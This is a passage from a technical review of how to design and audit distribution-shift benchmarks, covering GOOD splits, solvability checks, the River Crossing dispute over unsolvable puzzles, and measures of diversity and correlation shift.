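
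When the labels are noisy, the designer can avoid this problem by selecting by shape as well. The designer could keep all four combinations of shape and colour equally common, but have 90% of round red shapes labelled "circle" in training and 60% in the test, with the percentages swapped for round green shapes. Treating the square shapes in the mirror-image way would leave P(X) unchanged, and shape would still match the label 75% of the time. But the designer would have to measure the invariant feature in every item, and for molecules or X-rays that is usually the feature the model has to discover.

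*Hidden Covariate Shift* (Bouvier, Very and colleagues, 2019) names shifts like the one with noisy labels. In a hidden covariate shift, P(Y|X) may change, but P(Y|φ(X)) stays the same for some function φ of the input. In the toy example, φ extracts the shape, since a round shape has the label "circle" with probability 0.75 in both parts. The name describes the purpose of a GOOD concept split better than "concept shift" does, because a model passes by finding φ and ignoring the rest of the input.

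### What else differs between GOOD's splits

GOOD holds the dataset and the domain feature constant across its three kinds of split, but the amount of training data varies:

| Dataset and domain feature | Covariate | Concept | No shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV molecules, scaffold | 24,682 | 15,209 | 24,676 |
| Motif, base | 18,000 | 12,600 | 18,000 |
| Coloured digits, colour | 42,000 | 29,400 | 42,000 |
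| Sentences, length | 24,744 | 27,270 | 42,025 |
| arXiv papers, year | 57,073 | 62,083 | 101,605 |

In the HIV task, the concept split has 38% fewer training molecules than the covariate split. A method that does worse on the concept split may need more data. In the arXiv task, the no-shift split has 78% more training papers than the covariate split, so some of the performance gap between them could come from training set size.

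Cutting every training set down to the smallest size would fix this but would discard data. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026), for example, compares scaffold splits of six molecular datasets with random splits that have the same training and test sizes. A standard graph neural network scored lower on the scaffold split for five of the six datasets, by as much as 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unequal sizes can't explain those drops. But the comparison used only one untuned training run per split, so the smaller differences may be noise.

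The number of domains also differs between splits. The coloured digits come in seven colours for the covariate split and ten for the concept split, which needs one colour per digit. GOOD-Motif uses five bases for the covariate split and three for the concept split. These differences could partly explain why a method does better on one split than the other. The toy splits mostly avoid this problem by training on red and green in every condition and using blue only where the test requires a new colour.

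The assumption that the domain feature is independent of the label is harder to fix, because it may be false in real data. Gui and colleagues rely on it to keep concept shift out of their covariate splits. Without it, the label frequencies can change, as in the earlier example of small and large molecules. This happened in *Ego4OOD* (2026), a benchmark of first-person videos designed to have varied inputs with little concept shift. Each test holds out one recording location, and for at least one location this also changed how common each activity was.

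Label frequencies stay fixed in a concept split only if every label has the same average chance of inclusion. In the toy example, red circles have a chance of 0.72 and green circles 0.08, for an average of 0.40, the same as for squares. If the original data contained more red circles than green ones, the split would include more circles than squares with these probabilities.

### Cutting gradually

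A covariate split can also divide rows by the value of an input variable, instead of holding out whole domains. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares hard and soft versions of this split on data such as power plant measurements taken at different air temperatures. A hard split puts every row up to a temperature threshold in the training set and every row above it in the test set. A soft split assigns each row at random, with a probability that depends on the temperature, so both sets contain cool and hot days but in different proportions.

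If temperature is one of the model's inputs, the soft split is a pure covariate shift. Both sides of a soft split cover the same temperatures, so a designer can compare the outcomes of similar inputs on each side, which may not be possible with a hard split. But a soft split is an easier test, because the training set includes some of the inputs that are common in the test set. In a toy example, blue images might make up 10% of the training set and 80% of the test set.

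Using a soft split instead of a hard one doesn't prevent concept shift if the domain feature is missing from the input. One of the engineering datasets uses air-pollution sensors to estimate carbon monoxide, with calendar time as the domain feature. The model doesn't receive the date, so seasonal effects and sensor drift can change P(Y|X) in either kind of split. In the hard split, at most 1.6% of test points fell outside the training range on any single input, but winter conditions and ageing sensors had changed the relationship between the sensor readings and carbon monoxide.

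### Editing test items instead of selecting them

Test items selected for one feature also differ from the training items in any features correlated with it. Editing images avoids this. If a designer recolours a red circle blue, its size, position, background and label stay the same, and the original image serves as a control. Such edits are easy with coloured shapes but hard with X-rays, because there is no simple rule for working out how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on a different scanner.

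Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a generative model to make such edits. They used frontal X-rays of adults from PadChest, which contains more than 160,000 chest X-rays, and mammograms from EMBED, which contains more than 290,000. The model was trained on the images, the scanner type and, for the X-rays, the patient's recorded sex, but not on diagnoses. To edit an image, it infers hidden variables from the original, replaces one attribute, and generates a new image from the same hidden variables. Reusing them is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy.

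They then trained classifiers to detect pneumonia using X-rays from one scanner manufacturer, or from patients of one recorded sex, and tested them on the other. For the mammograms, they trained classifiers to grade breast density on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others. They used three model architectures and trained each one three times.

To test whether the edited images predicted real performance, Stammel and colleagues needed real OOD test sets that differed from the ID sets in little besides scanner or sex. Pneumonia appeared in 6.1% of X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and 2.0% from the other's. Their performance measure, average precision, tends to rise when the condition is more common, so an unmatched comparison would have been misleading. They dropped images until each real OOD set had the same mix of pneumonia and age groups as its ID counterpart.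 The edited sets had the same size and label frequencies as the real OOD sets.

Matching used up a lot of data. One of the real test sets for a combined change of scanner and sex had only 910 images, 65 of them with pneumonia. Editing can change both attributes at once without needing labelled patients who have both.

The table compares the edited images with five ordinary perturbations, such as blurring or higher contrast. It reports how strongly the change in performance on the altered images correlates with the change on the real OOD images.

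| Shift | Correlation, edited images | Correlation, best ordinary perturbation | Edited images got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The first correlation pools 18 classifiers, nine for each direction of the scanner shift. Performance fell in one direction and rose in the other, and predicting that difference alone is enough to produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ was only 0.49. It is the number of classifier pairs that two tests rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the 153 pairs here, 81 have one classifier from each group. If the edited images separated the two groups perfectly but ranked the classifiers within each group at random, τ would be about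 81/153, or 0.53. These figures therefore provide no evidence that the edited images can identify the most robust classifier for a particular scanner shift.

The evidence is better for the other X-ray shifts. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, again with two groups of nine, so the ranking based on the edited images must have been partly correct within the groups. For the combined shift, τ was 0.83, compared with the roughly 0.77 that perfect separation of the four groups alone would give.

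On mammograms, the edited images gave less accurate estimates of the size of the change. For one scanner, their average error was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 from a simple brightness correction. For another, all five ordinary perturbations gave more accurate estimates.

The method also needs images from the target scanner so the generator can learn what they look like. These images don't need diagnoses, but the method can't test a classifier on a scanner that has produced no images yet.

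A more serious worry is that an edit may change more than it should. Since pneumonia was three times as common with one manufacturer, a generator trained without diagnoses might learn some signs of pneumonia as part of that scanner's style. Changing the scanner would then add or remove signs of disease without changing the label, turning a covariate shift into a concept shift. Stammel and colleagues warn that editing for recorded sex may similarly alter features that merely correlate with it. They suggest having radiologists evaluate the images in future work.

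The generator may also leave traces of its own, such as a slight blur. A designer can test for this by running the original images through the generator with every attribute unchanged. These regenerated images are the no-shift control for an edited test set, and any drop in performance on them comes from the generator.

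## Checking that the shift can be solved

A tester can isolate one shift perfectly and still set a test that no model could pass. Three questions help to rule this out:

1. Does a single rule exist that works on both the training and the test distribution?
2. Do the training data, together with any stated assumptions, single out that rule?
3. Can a learner find the rule with a realistic amount of data and computation?

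A shift is *solvable* if the answers to the first two questions are yes. The third question is separate because a solvable shift may still be too hard in practice.

### The best possible score

In the toy dataset with flipped labels, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both the training and test sets, while colour matches it 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. A model that relies on shape will score 75% on the test, and one that relies on colour will score 10%. The benchmark is therefore 75% rather than 100%, and a model that scores 72% has done nearly as well as it could.

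A rule that reversed the colours would score 90% on the test but only 10% in training, so nothing in the training data favours it. No rule based on shape and colour can average more than 75% across training and test, because in an equal mixture of the two, 75% of round shapes have the label "circle" whatever their colour.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give a general version of this idea in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. The *joint error* λ is the lowest sum of training error and test error that any one rule can achieve, which is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 here. For any rule h that the learner might choose,

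test error(h) ≤ training error(h) + D + λ

D is the largest difference between training and test in how often two candidate rules disagree. If the only candidates are the shape rule and the colour rule, they disagree on 30% of training images and 70% of test images, so D is 0.4. The colour rule's bound is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.0, and its true test error is 0.9. The shape rule's bound is 1.15, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. A high bound therefore doesn't prove that a model will fail. Calculating λ requires labelled test data, so a tester can use it to check a split, but a learner can't use it to choose a rule.

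### When several rules fit the training data

Suppose every training circle is red and every training square is green. A model can score 100% in training by using either shape or colour, and adding more such images won't show which rule is intended. If the test reverses the colours, a model that learned colour will score 0%. This shows that the model learned colour when either rule fit the training data, which may be worth knowing, but not that it is unable to learn shape. To find out whether it can, the tester could train the same model on images in which colour doesn't predict the label.

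A test on a new colour has a similar problem, because red and green training images don't determine the labels of blue shapes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, under covariate shift, a learner with labelled training data and unlabelled test data can fail if the inputs differ too much, even when the joint error is low, meaning that some candidate rule does well on both distributions. The learner can also fail when the inputs are similar, if no candidate rule does well on both. For blue shapes, the designer has to add the assumption that colour never affects the label.

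Gui and colleagues try to supply this information through the training environments, which should differ from one another in the same way that the test data differ from the training data, but to a lesser degree. In a covariate split, the environments have different colours, so a method can learn that colour is irrelevant. In a concept split, the correlation between colour and label varies across environments.

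In the flipped-label images, colour might match the label 95% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other, while shape matches it 75% of the time in both. A method can then reject colour because its match rate changes between environments, even though colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

Identifying the stable feature depends on knowing which image came from which environment. In the pooled data, colour matches the label 90% of the time and shape 75%. A different dataset could produce the same pool with colour at 90% in both environments and shape at 80% in one and 70% in the other (assuming that shape and colour are independent given the label). In that dataset, colour is the stable feature. A learner that sees only the pool can't tell the two datasets apart, so whichever feature it chooses will be wrong for one of them. Environment labels or an outside assumption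 about which feature is stable would help, but more images wouldn't.

### Why environments may not be enough

Gui and colleagues describe their shifts only as "potentially solvable". One reason for this caution is that a correlation changing from 95% to 85% in training doesn't imply that it could fall to 10% in the test. Solving the shift therefore requires assuming that anything that varies a little in training might vary a lot in the test.

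The number of environments matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) cites a result that IRM can fail to discard spurious features unless there are more environments than spurious features. So two environments might be too few if colour and background are both spurious.

They also prove that a relationship can be stable across every training environment and still break in the test. Suppose the label follows shape for solid figures and is reversed for hollow ones, and 10% of the figures in every training environment are hollow. Shape alone predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in each environment, so the relationship looks invariant. If half the test figures are hollow, shape alone is right only 50% of the time. A model needs both shape and fill to predict the label reliably,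 but comparing the training environments doesn't reveal that shape alone is not enough.

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give an example in which even the choice of ceiling is tricky. The label depends on whether an odd number of ten binary causes equal 1, except that hidden noise flips it 20% of the time. A feature W reveals almost all of the flips in the two training domains but is useless for this in the test domain. A feature Z copies the label 90% of the time and copies W otherwise. Three rules have these error rates:

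| Rule uses | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The rule with W has the lowest error in both training domains. Its error differs by only three points between them, and the error of the rule with Z differs by two, so a tester could hardly predict from these rates that only the rule with W will fail in the third domain. A tester who assumed that no rule could do better than one using the ten causes would also underestimate the achievable accuracy, because Z is an effect of the label and still helps predict it in all three domains.

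When the training data and causal assumptions don't determine the test error, collecting more training data doesn't help. Jalaldoust and colleagues instead calculate the worst test error consistent with both. A designer could use this bound to check whether a split is solvable under the stated assumptions.

### When the rule is too hard to find

Even if the data single out a rule, finding it may take too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs datasets in which one hidden combination of a few features predicts the label the same way in every environment, while a spurious feature's relation to the label varies. Exhaustive search can find the hidden combination from a reasonable number of samples, but it takes exponential time. Choosing 4 features out of 20 means checking 4,845 sets, and choosing 20 out of 200 means checking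 more than 10²⁷.

Zhou and colleagues prove that any fast (polynomial-time) algorithm that succeeded on these datasets would also solve another problem that they assume is hard. The assumption is motivated by the difficulty of finding a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random graph, but they say it doesn't follow directly from existing results. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that some solvable shifts may be too hard for any fast algorithm, but it isn't evidence that coloured shapes are among them.

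Their results on the variety of environments are more useful to a designer. In a linear model, and under conditions that include enough variation in every spurious direction, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number that are invariant, E the number of environments, and γ a measure of how much the spurious features differ between environments. Halving γ quadruples the number of samples needed. If the relation between the spurious features and the label is identical in every environment, no amount of data is enough.

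In experiments with synthetic data, the method found 20% of the invariant features when γ was 0.1 and 100% when γ was 0.6. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search, although these datasets differed from those in the proof.

The experiments on real images are harder to interpret. For CelebA (celebrity faces) and Waterbirds (birds on land and water backgrounds), the "high diversity" condition removed a strong spurious correlation that all the environments had shared. ERM's accuracy on its worst group rose from 76% to 89% on CelebA and from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds. ERM doesn't use environment labels, so its gains must come from the weaker correlation, which may also account for much of the improvement in other methods.

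Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and looking at the range. In the flipped-label example, colour's correlation is 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, while shape's is 0.5 in both. This check takes little compute and can be run before training, but for images or text the designer first needs to know which features to measure.

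### Reference models and human scores

Training a model on the test distribution shows whether the test labels are predictable. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) compare models trained this way with models facing the shift in *WILDS*, a benchmark of real-world shifts. One of its datasets, iWildCam, has test images from cameras that weren't used in training. If a model trained on images from those new cameras also does badly, the images may be hard to classify even without the shift.

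But a good score from a model trained on the test distribution doesn't show that the original training data were sufficient. In the flipped-label example, such a model would learn the reversed colours and score 90%, well above the fair target of 75%. If the test set labelled red squares as circles, the model could score 100% even though no single rule fits both the training and test labels.

Koh and colleagues also use a version that trains on a mixture of data from both distributions, which is a better check on whether a common rule exists. With an equal mixture of the flipped-label data, colour no longer predicts the label, and the model scores 75% on each distribution. The check can still mislead if something such as the scanner identifies which distribution an item came from, because the model can then learn a separate rule for each.

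Another reference is a model that can't see the spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues trained one on greyscale versions of Colored MNIST and compared it with models that saw the colours:

| Training images | Greyscale | Trained to suppress colour | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

With 500 images, ERM was wrong on 31% of the test and the greyscale model on 18%, so more than half of ERM's errors would probably have occurred even without misleading colour. With 2,000 images, the gap between the two models shrank from 13 points to 3.

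The greyscale score shows that the remaining features are enough, but not that a model trained on colour images could learn to ignore colour. A greyscale model could score 100% even if every training circle were red and every training square green. Some features, such as molecular size, are also hard to remove without destroying the rest of the input.

Human scores can show that a task is possible, and whether one test is harder than another. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) note that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, while language models did worse. This suggests that the 2025 problems weren't harder, and that the models may have seen the 2024 problems in training.

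People also bring knowledge that isn't in the training data. Anyone asked to sort circles from squares will ignore colour because they know what the words mean. For a fairer comparison, the tester could show people the same training images with the labels "A" and "B". If all the A's were red circles and all the B's were green squares, people would also have to guess whether the labels referred to colour or shape.

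### A formal test of fairness

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, check solvability by building a simple learner that is certain to pass. Their tasks combine parts step by step to reach an answer, as in arithmetic. The learner knows how the parts fit together and memorises the result of every operation it sees. A training set is *fair* if this learner can work out the complete rule from it. It can do this if every operation appears in training with every input it could receive.

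Their small example uses true (T) and false (F), the operator ⇒ ("if ... then"), ¬ ("not") and ε, which leaves a value unchanged:

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T ⇒ εT |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F ⇒ ¬F |
| F ⇒ εT | F ⇒ εF |

The learner can evaluate T ⇒ ¬T, which it has never seen, using two steps from its training examples. F ⇒ ¬T includes the step that ¬T is false, and T ⇒ εF includes the step that "if true then false" is false. If ¬T never appeared in training, the data would fit ¬ meaning either "not" or "always true", and the test would be unfair. Geiger and colleagues show that three tasks from earlier studies were unfair in this way because they held out every example of a particular combination.

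They then built a much larger fair task, in which models had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The models trained on 500,000 sentence pairs. Guessing would score 33%, and the baseline learner scored 100%. Four standard neural networks scored between 47% and 54%, although one reached 98% on the training data. Two networks designed to combine both sentences along the same tree structure scored 80% and 90%.

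The failures therefore can't come from missing information, at least for a learner that knows the structure. The standard networks didn't know it, so the data may not have been enough for them to identify the right rule. Geiger and colleagues attribute the failures to the architecture, which fits the better results of the two specialised networks. For the test to be fair, training also had to include the correct answer for every intermediate step. When they withheld those answers, every model failed the hardest version of the task, as expected from an unfair test.

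Few real datasets come with a known set of operations, but a designer can still write down the assumptions a model is supposed to make, build a simple solver based on them, and run it on the training data. For the toy images, the solver could measure shape and colour and choose whichever single feature best predicts the label. It passes the clean test when the colour correlation is 90%, finds the two features equally predictive when the correlation is 100%, and chooses colour in the flipped-label data. To choose correctly there, it also needs to assume that the right feature is equally predictive in every environment.

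### A doubtful case: GOOD-WebKB

The task in GOOD-WebKB is to sort university web pages into five classes, and the covariate split holds out pages by university. ERM scored 14.29% on the OOD test set, compared with 38.25% on the ID test set and 47.85% in the no-shift split. The OOD test set has only 126 pages, so ERM classified 18 correctly on average.

Random guessing among the five classes would get about 25 of the 126 pages right. Always choosing the most common class would get at least 26 right, because that class must contain at least a fifth of the pages. The best of the nine methods tested on this dataset averaged 24.61%, or 31 pages. The standard error for a score near 20% on 126 pages is about 3.6 percentage points, so even this method may be no better than guessing.

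The no-shift score suggests that a realistic target is closer to 48% than to 100%. But that score is an average over universities and comes from a model trained on 370 pages instead of 244. It doesn't show how well any model could do on the held-out university.

It is also unclear whether the training data are enough to identify a rule that also works at the held-out university. University is metadata, so holding one out could change P(Y|X), as with publication year. Alternatively, 244 pages may be too few. Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, raised the ID score, measured on the training universities, to 54.65% but barely improved the OOD score, which reached only 17.46%, or 22 pages.

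Training and testing on different pages from the held-out university would show whether a model can predict its labels. Adding some of its pages to the original training set would test whether one rule can fit all the universities. People could also label a sample of pages from every university to check that the classes mean the same thing. Until someone runs these checks, the 14.29% is weak evidence that ERM can't handle a change of university.

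### Puzzles with no solution

A dispute in 2025 showed what can happen when testers don't check that a task can be solved. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave language models larger and larger versions of four kinds of puzzle. The models included versions of Claude, DeepSeek and o3-mini that reason at length before answering. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which the team took as evidence of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning.

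In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three pairs and three people in larger ones. Puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution, because a boat for three is too small.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed this out within days and noted that the scoring counted every answer to an impossible puzzle as a failure. Lawsen wrote that models were losing marks for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems" but gave no examples of their answers to these puzzles. Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, which went viral. According to the news site The Decoder, Lawsen later said the comment was a joke and full of errors.

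The point about River Crossing also holds without Lawsen. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, had already proved that the related missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three. The Apple version has stricter rules about actors and agents, so any solution to it would also solve the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, made the same criticism and argued that evaluations often fail for such mundane reasons.

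In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They explained that these need a boat for four, which changes the structure of the problem, but didn't acknowledge that the original puzzles were impossible. They said their conclusion still holds because most models fail with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

That reply is correct about the models they tested. But in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a two-person boat, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

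The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 moves, without anyone being separated from their agent. Shojaee and colleagues are therefore right that a bigger boat changes the problem. Large River Crossing puzzles are impossible with a boat for three and repetitive with a boat for four, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty with either boat.

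Tower of Hanoi, another of the four puzzles, always has a solution, but it may be too long to write out. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens (short pieces of text) per move, a 15-disk solution needs about 330,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised version.

The limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, which need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. The first mistake typically came after about 40 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues prompted Gemini for a few moves at a time and still saw its success rate drop at around eight disks. This is better evidence of a real weakness, though perhaps a narrow one. Chan found that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would respond that the task was too long, give the correct algorithm, and then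 write a wrong answer without working through the steps.

Lawsen reported, from a small number of trials, that several models could write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks. According to Chan, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answers this kind of objection by saying that a generally intelligent system should be able to carry out the steps reliably itself. The two sides disagree about which skill the test should measure, whereas the River Crossing error was a matter of fact.

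It would also have been easy to catch. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), a later study that uses River Crossing, counts 2²ᴺ⁺¹ possible arrangements of people and boat, or 8,192 for six pairs. A short program can search all of them for a route from start to finish. A tester who wants to keep some impossible puzzles can tell the models that a puzzle may have no solution, and mark "no solution" as the correct answer for those.

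## Measuring which shifts a finished split contains

A split can be solvable and still contain shifts that nobody planned. A designer can look for them by auditing the finished split, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Compare the label frequencies in the training and test parts.
2. Compare every recorded attribute, both overall and within each label.
3. Train a classifier to tell training items from test items.
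4. Estimate how the label depends on the input in each part.

The first two steps only require counting. The third requires a trained model but no labels. The fourth requires labelled test data and usually several models, and its results are the hardest to trust. Running every step on a random split of the same data also helps, because any difference found there is noise.

### Counting labels and attributes

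Comparing attributes within each label is necessary because the overall frequencies can hide a shift, as they do in the toy concept split.

Some differences will arise by chance. If a designer randomly divides images into 3,200 for training and 1,600 for testing, the difference in the share of circles has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Comparing many attributes will also turn up some that look significant, so for the 40 attributes recorded for each celebrity photograph in CelebA, about two would pass the usual 5% significance threshold even in a random split. In a very large dataset, even tiny differences become significant, so the size of a difference is a better guide than its p-value.

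### Telling training items from test items

A classifier can find differences in features that nobody recorded, or in combinations of features. The designer mixes equal numbers of training and test items, trains the classifier on some of them, and measures its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy of 50% means that it found no difference. Ye and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the accuracy can't exceed

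½ Σ max(p(x), q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in the training and test parts. This ceiling is 50% for the toy no-shift split and 100% for the covariate split, where every test image is blue. For the concept split it is 90%, because red circles and green squares are nine times as common in training as in the test, and the reverse is true of red squares and green circles.

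Plain logistic regression on colour and shape would stay at 50% on the concept split, because it adds up each feature's separate effect and neither feature differs on its own. A decision tree or neural network can do better, because it can use the two features in combination.

Running the classifier a second time with the label as an extra input can reveal a new labelling rule. Suppose the red squares in the no-shift test set are relabelled as circles. The images haven't changed, so a classifier that sees only images stays at 50% accuracy. One that also sees the labels can reach 62.5%, because it can tell with certainty which set each red square came from, and guesses the rest. Red squares make up a quarter of the items.

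High classifier accuracy doesn't mean that the shift is harmful. A small watermark on every test image would let the classifier identify those images perfectly, but might not affect the model being tested at all. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) faces a similar problem with four engineering simulations. Its models predict the result of a simulation, such as how a metal slab deforms during rolling, from settings such as the slab's thickness. Each simulation has an easy, a medium and a hard split, which divide the data by the simulation's most important setting.

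Setinek and colleagues warn that the gap between settings can be a misleading guide to difficulty, so they also compare the simulated results. They use the Proxy A-distance, usually defined as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier that separates the two parts. It is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. By this definition, their distances correspond to the following classifier accuracies:

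| Simulation | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| Sheet metal forming | 66% | 73% | 78% |
| Electric motor | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| Heatsink | 69% | 94% | over 99% |

The accuracy rises with the intended difficulty in every simulation, but the difficulty labels aren't comparable between simulations. The two parts of the "easy" hot-rolling split are much easier to tell apart than those of the "hard" motor split. The medium and hard hot-rolling splits have almost the same accuracy.

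### Diversity shift and correlation shift

The classifier's accuracy doesn't indicate what kind of shift it found. Ye and colleagues' measures of diversity shift and correlation shift are meant to do this. Let z be a value of some feature that doesn't determine the label, such as colour. S is the set of values that occur in only one part, and T is the set of values that occur in both. Then

D_div = ½ Σ_(z in S) |p(z) − q(z)|

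D_cor = ½ Σ_(z in T) √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z. The square root gives less weight to values that are rare in either part. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

In the toy covariate split, red and green each make up half of the training images and blue makes up all of the test images. No colour occurs in both parts, so the correlation shift is 0. The diversity shift is

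½ (|0.5 − 0| + |0.5 − 0| + |0 − 1|) = 1

In the concept split, both colours occur in both parts, so the diversity shift is 0. The probability that a red image is a circle falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a difference of 0.8. The difference is the same for squares and for green images, so the correlation shift is

½ [0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8)] = 0.8

These measures can miss a change in how often a feature occurs. Suppose 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images are red, the rest are green, and colour is independent of the label in both sets. Both measures are 0 because both colours occur in both sets and neither predicts the label. Yet this is a large covariate shift, of the kind that a soft split creates.

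Designers often don't know which features to measure, so Ye and colleagues have a network find them:

1. Train a network to tell training items from test items, using both the item and its label. Sample each label equally often in each part, which removes any label shift.
2. Take the features that the network has learned (eight numbers per item) and put them on a common scale.
3. Estimate how densely the training items and the test items fill each region of this feature space. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bump at each item and adding up the bumps.
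4. Draw 10,000 random points from a density fitted to all the items.
5. Use the points where either density is almost zero to estimate diversity shift, and the points where both are clearly above zero to estimate correlation shift. The second estimate also needs a separate density for each label, from which Bayes' theorem gives p(y|z) and q(y|z).

Label frequencies need a separate check because of the first step. The fifth step uses a different threshold for each measure, so a point whose lower density falls between the two thresholds counts towards neither measure.

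Ye and colleagues tested this procedure on Colored MNIST. They set the correlation between colour and digit class to 0.1 in the training set and to 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 in the test set. If these numbers are the shares of images whose colour matches the class, the formula gives correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were in the right order but a little low, at 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. When they made the test digits blue instead, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93 and the correlation shift was 0.00. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of how much two distributions differ, ranged only from 0.06 to 0.08 as the correlation changed.

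### Where known datasets fall

The estimates for well-known image datasets mostly lie close to one axis or the other:

| Dataset | What it contains | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons and sketches | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Wildlife at different camera sites | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from different hospitals | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
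| DomainNet | Objects in several visual styles | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | Everyday objects in four styles | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Coloured digits | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | Hair colour, correlated with gender | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | Animals and vehicles in four surroundings | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-R | Drawings, sculptures and other renditions | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
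| ImageNet-V2 | A new test set that imitates the original | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

The most surprising estimate is the correlation shift of 0.49 for ImageNet-V2, which is close to that of Colored MNIST even though its images look almost the same as the original ImageNet test images. Models score lower on ImageNet-V2, and Ye and colleagues think this shift partly explains why. But ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, which is very few for estimating a separate density for each class in eight dimensions. Noise in those densities would look like a change in p(y|z). Repeating the estimate with ten randomly chosen images per class from ImageNet itself would show how much of the 0.49 is noise.

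There is reason to be cautious about other figures too. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1. ImageNet-R has a diversity shift of only 0.06, although it replaces photographs with drawings and sculptures, much as PACS does.

For NICO, the estimate can be compared with actual counts. On snow, Ye and colleagues' training images show 30 animals and 790 vehicles, and their test images show 90 animals and 10 vehicles. The other three surroundings follow the same pattern or its reverse. Applying the formula to these counts gives a correlation shift of about 0.86, compared with the estimate of 0.24. The estimate may be low because the network did not learn to recognise the surroundings well, or because 400 test images were too few. When an attribute is recorded, it is better to use the counts.

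The choice of network affects the estimates too. On Colored MNIST, the average correlation shift was 0.79 with the smallest network and 0.64 with the much larger ResNet-18. With EfficientNet, the estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 rounds of training and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. Ye and colleagues report that t-tests found no significant differences between networks. However, their p-values match those from a test that pools the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all close to zero, and pooling them hides the differences. A t-test on the correlation estimates alone shows a clear difference between the smallest network and ResNet-18.

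### Covariate and concept shift in NICO++

NICO++, a successor to NICO, has more than 200,000 images of 80 categories in surroundings such as grass and water. Zhang, He and colleagues (*NICO++*, 2022) compare it with other datasets by measuring covariate shift and concept shift, using the formal definition of each.

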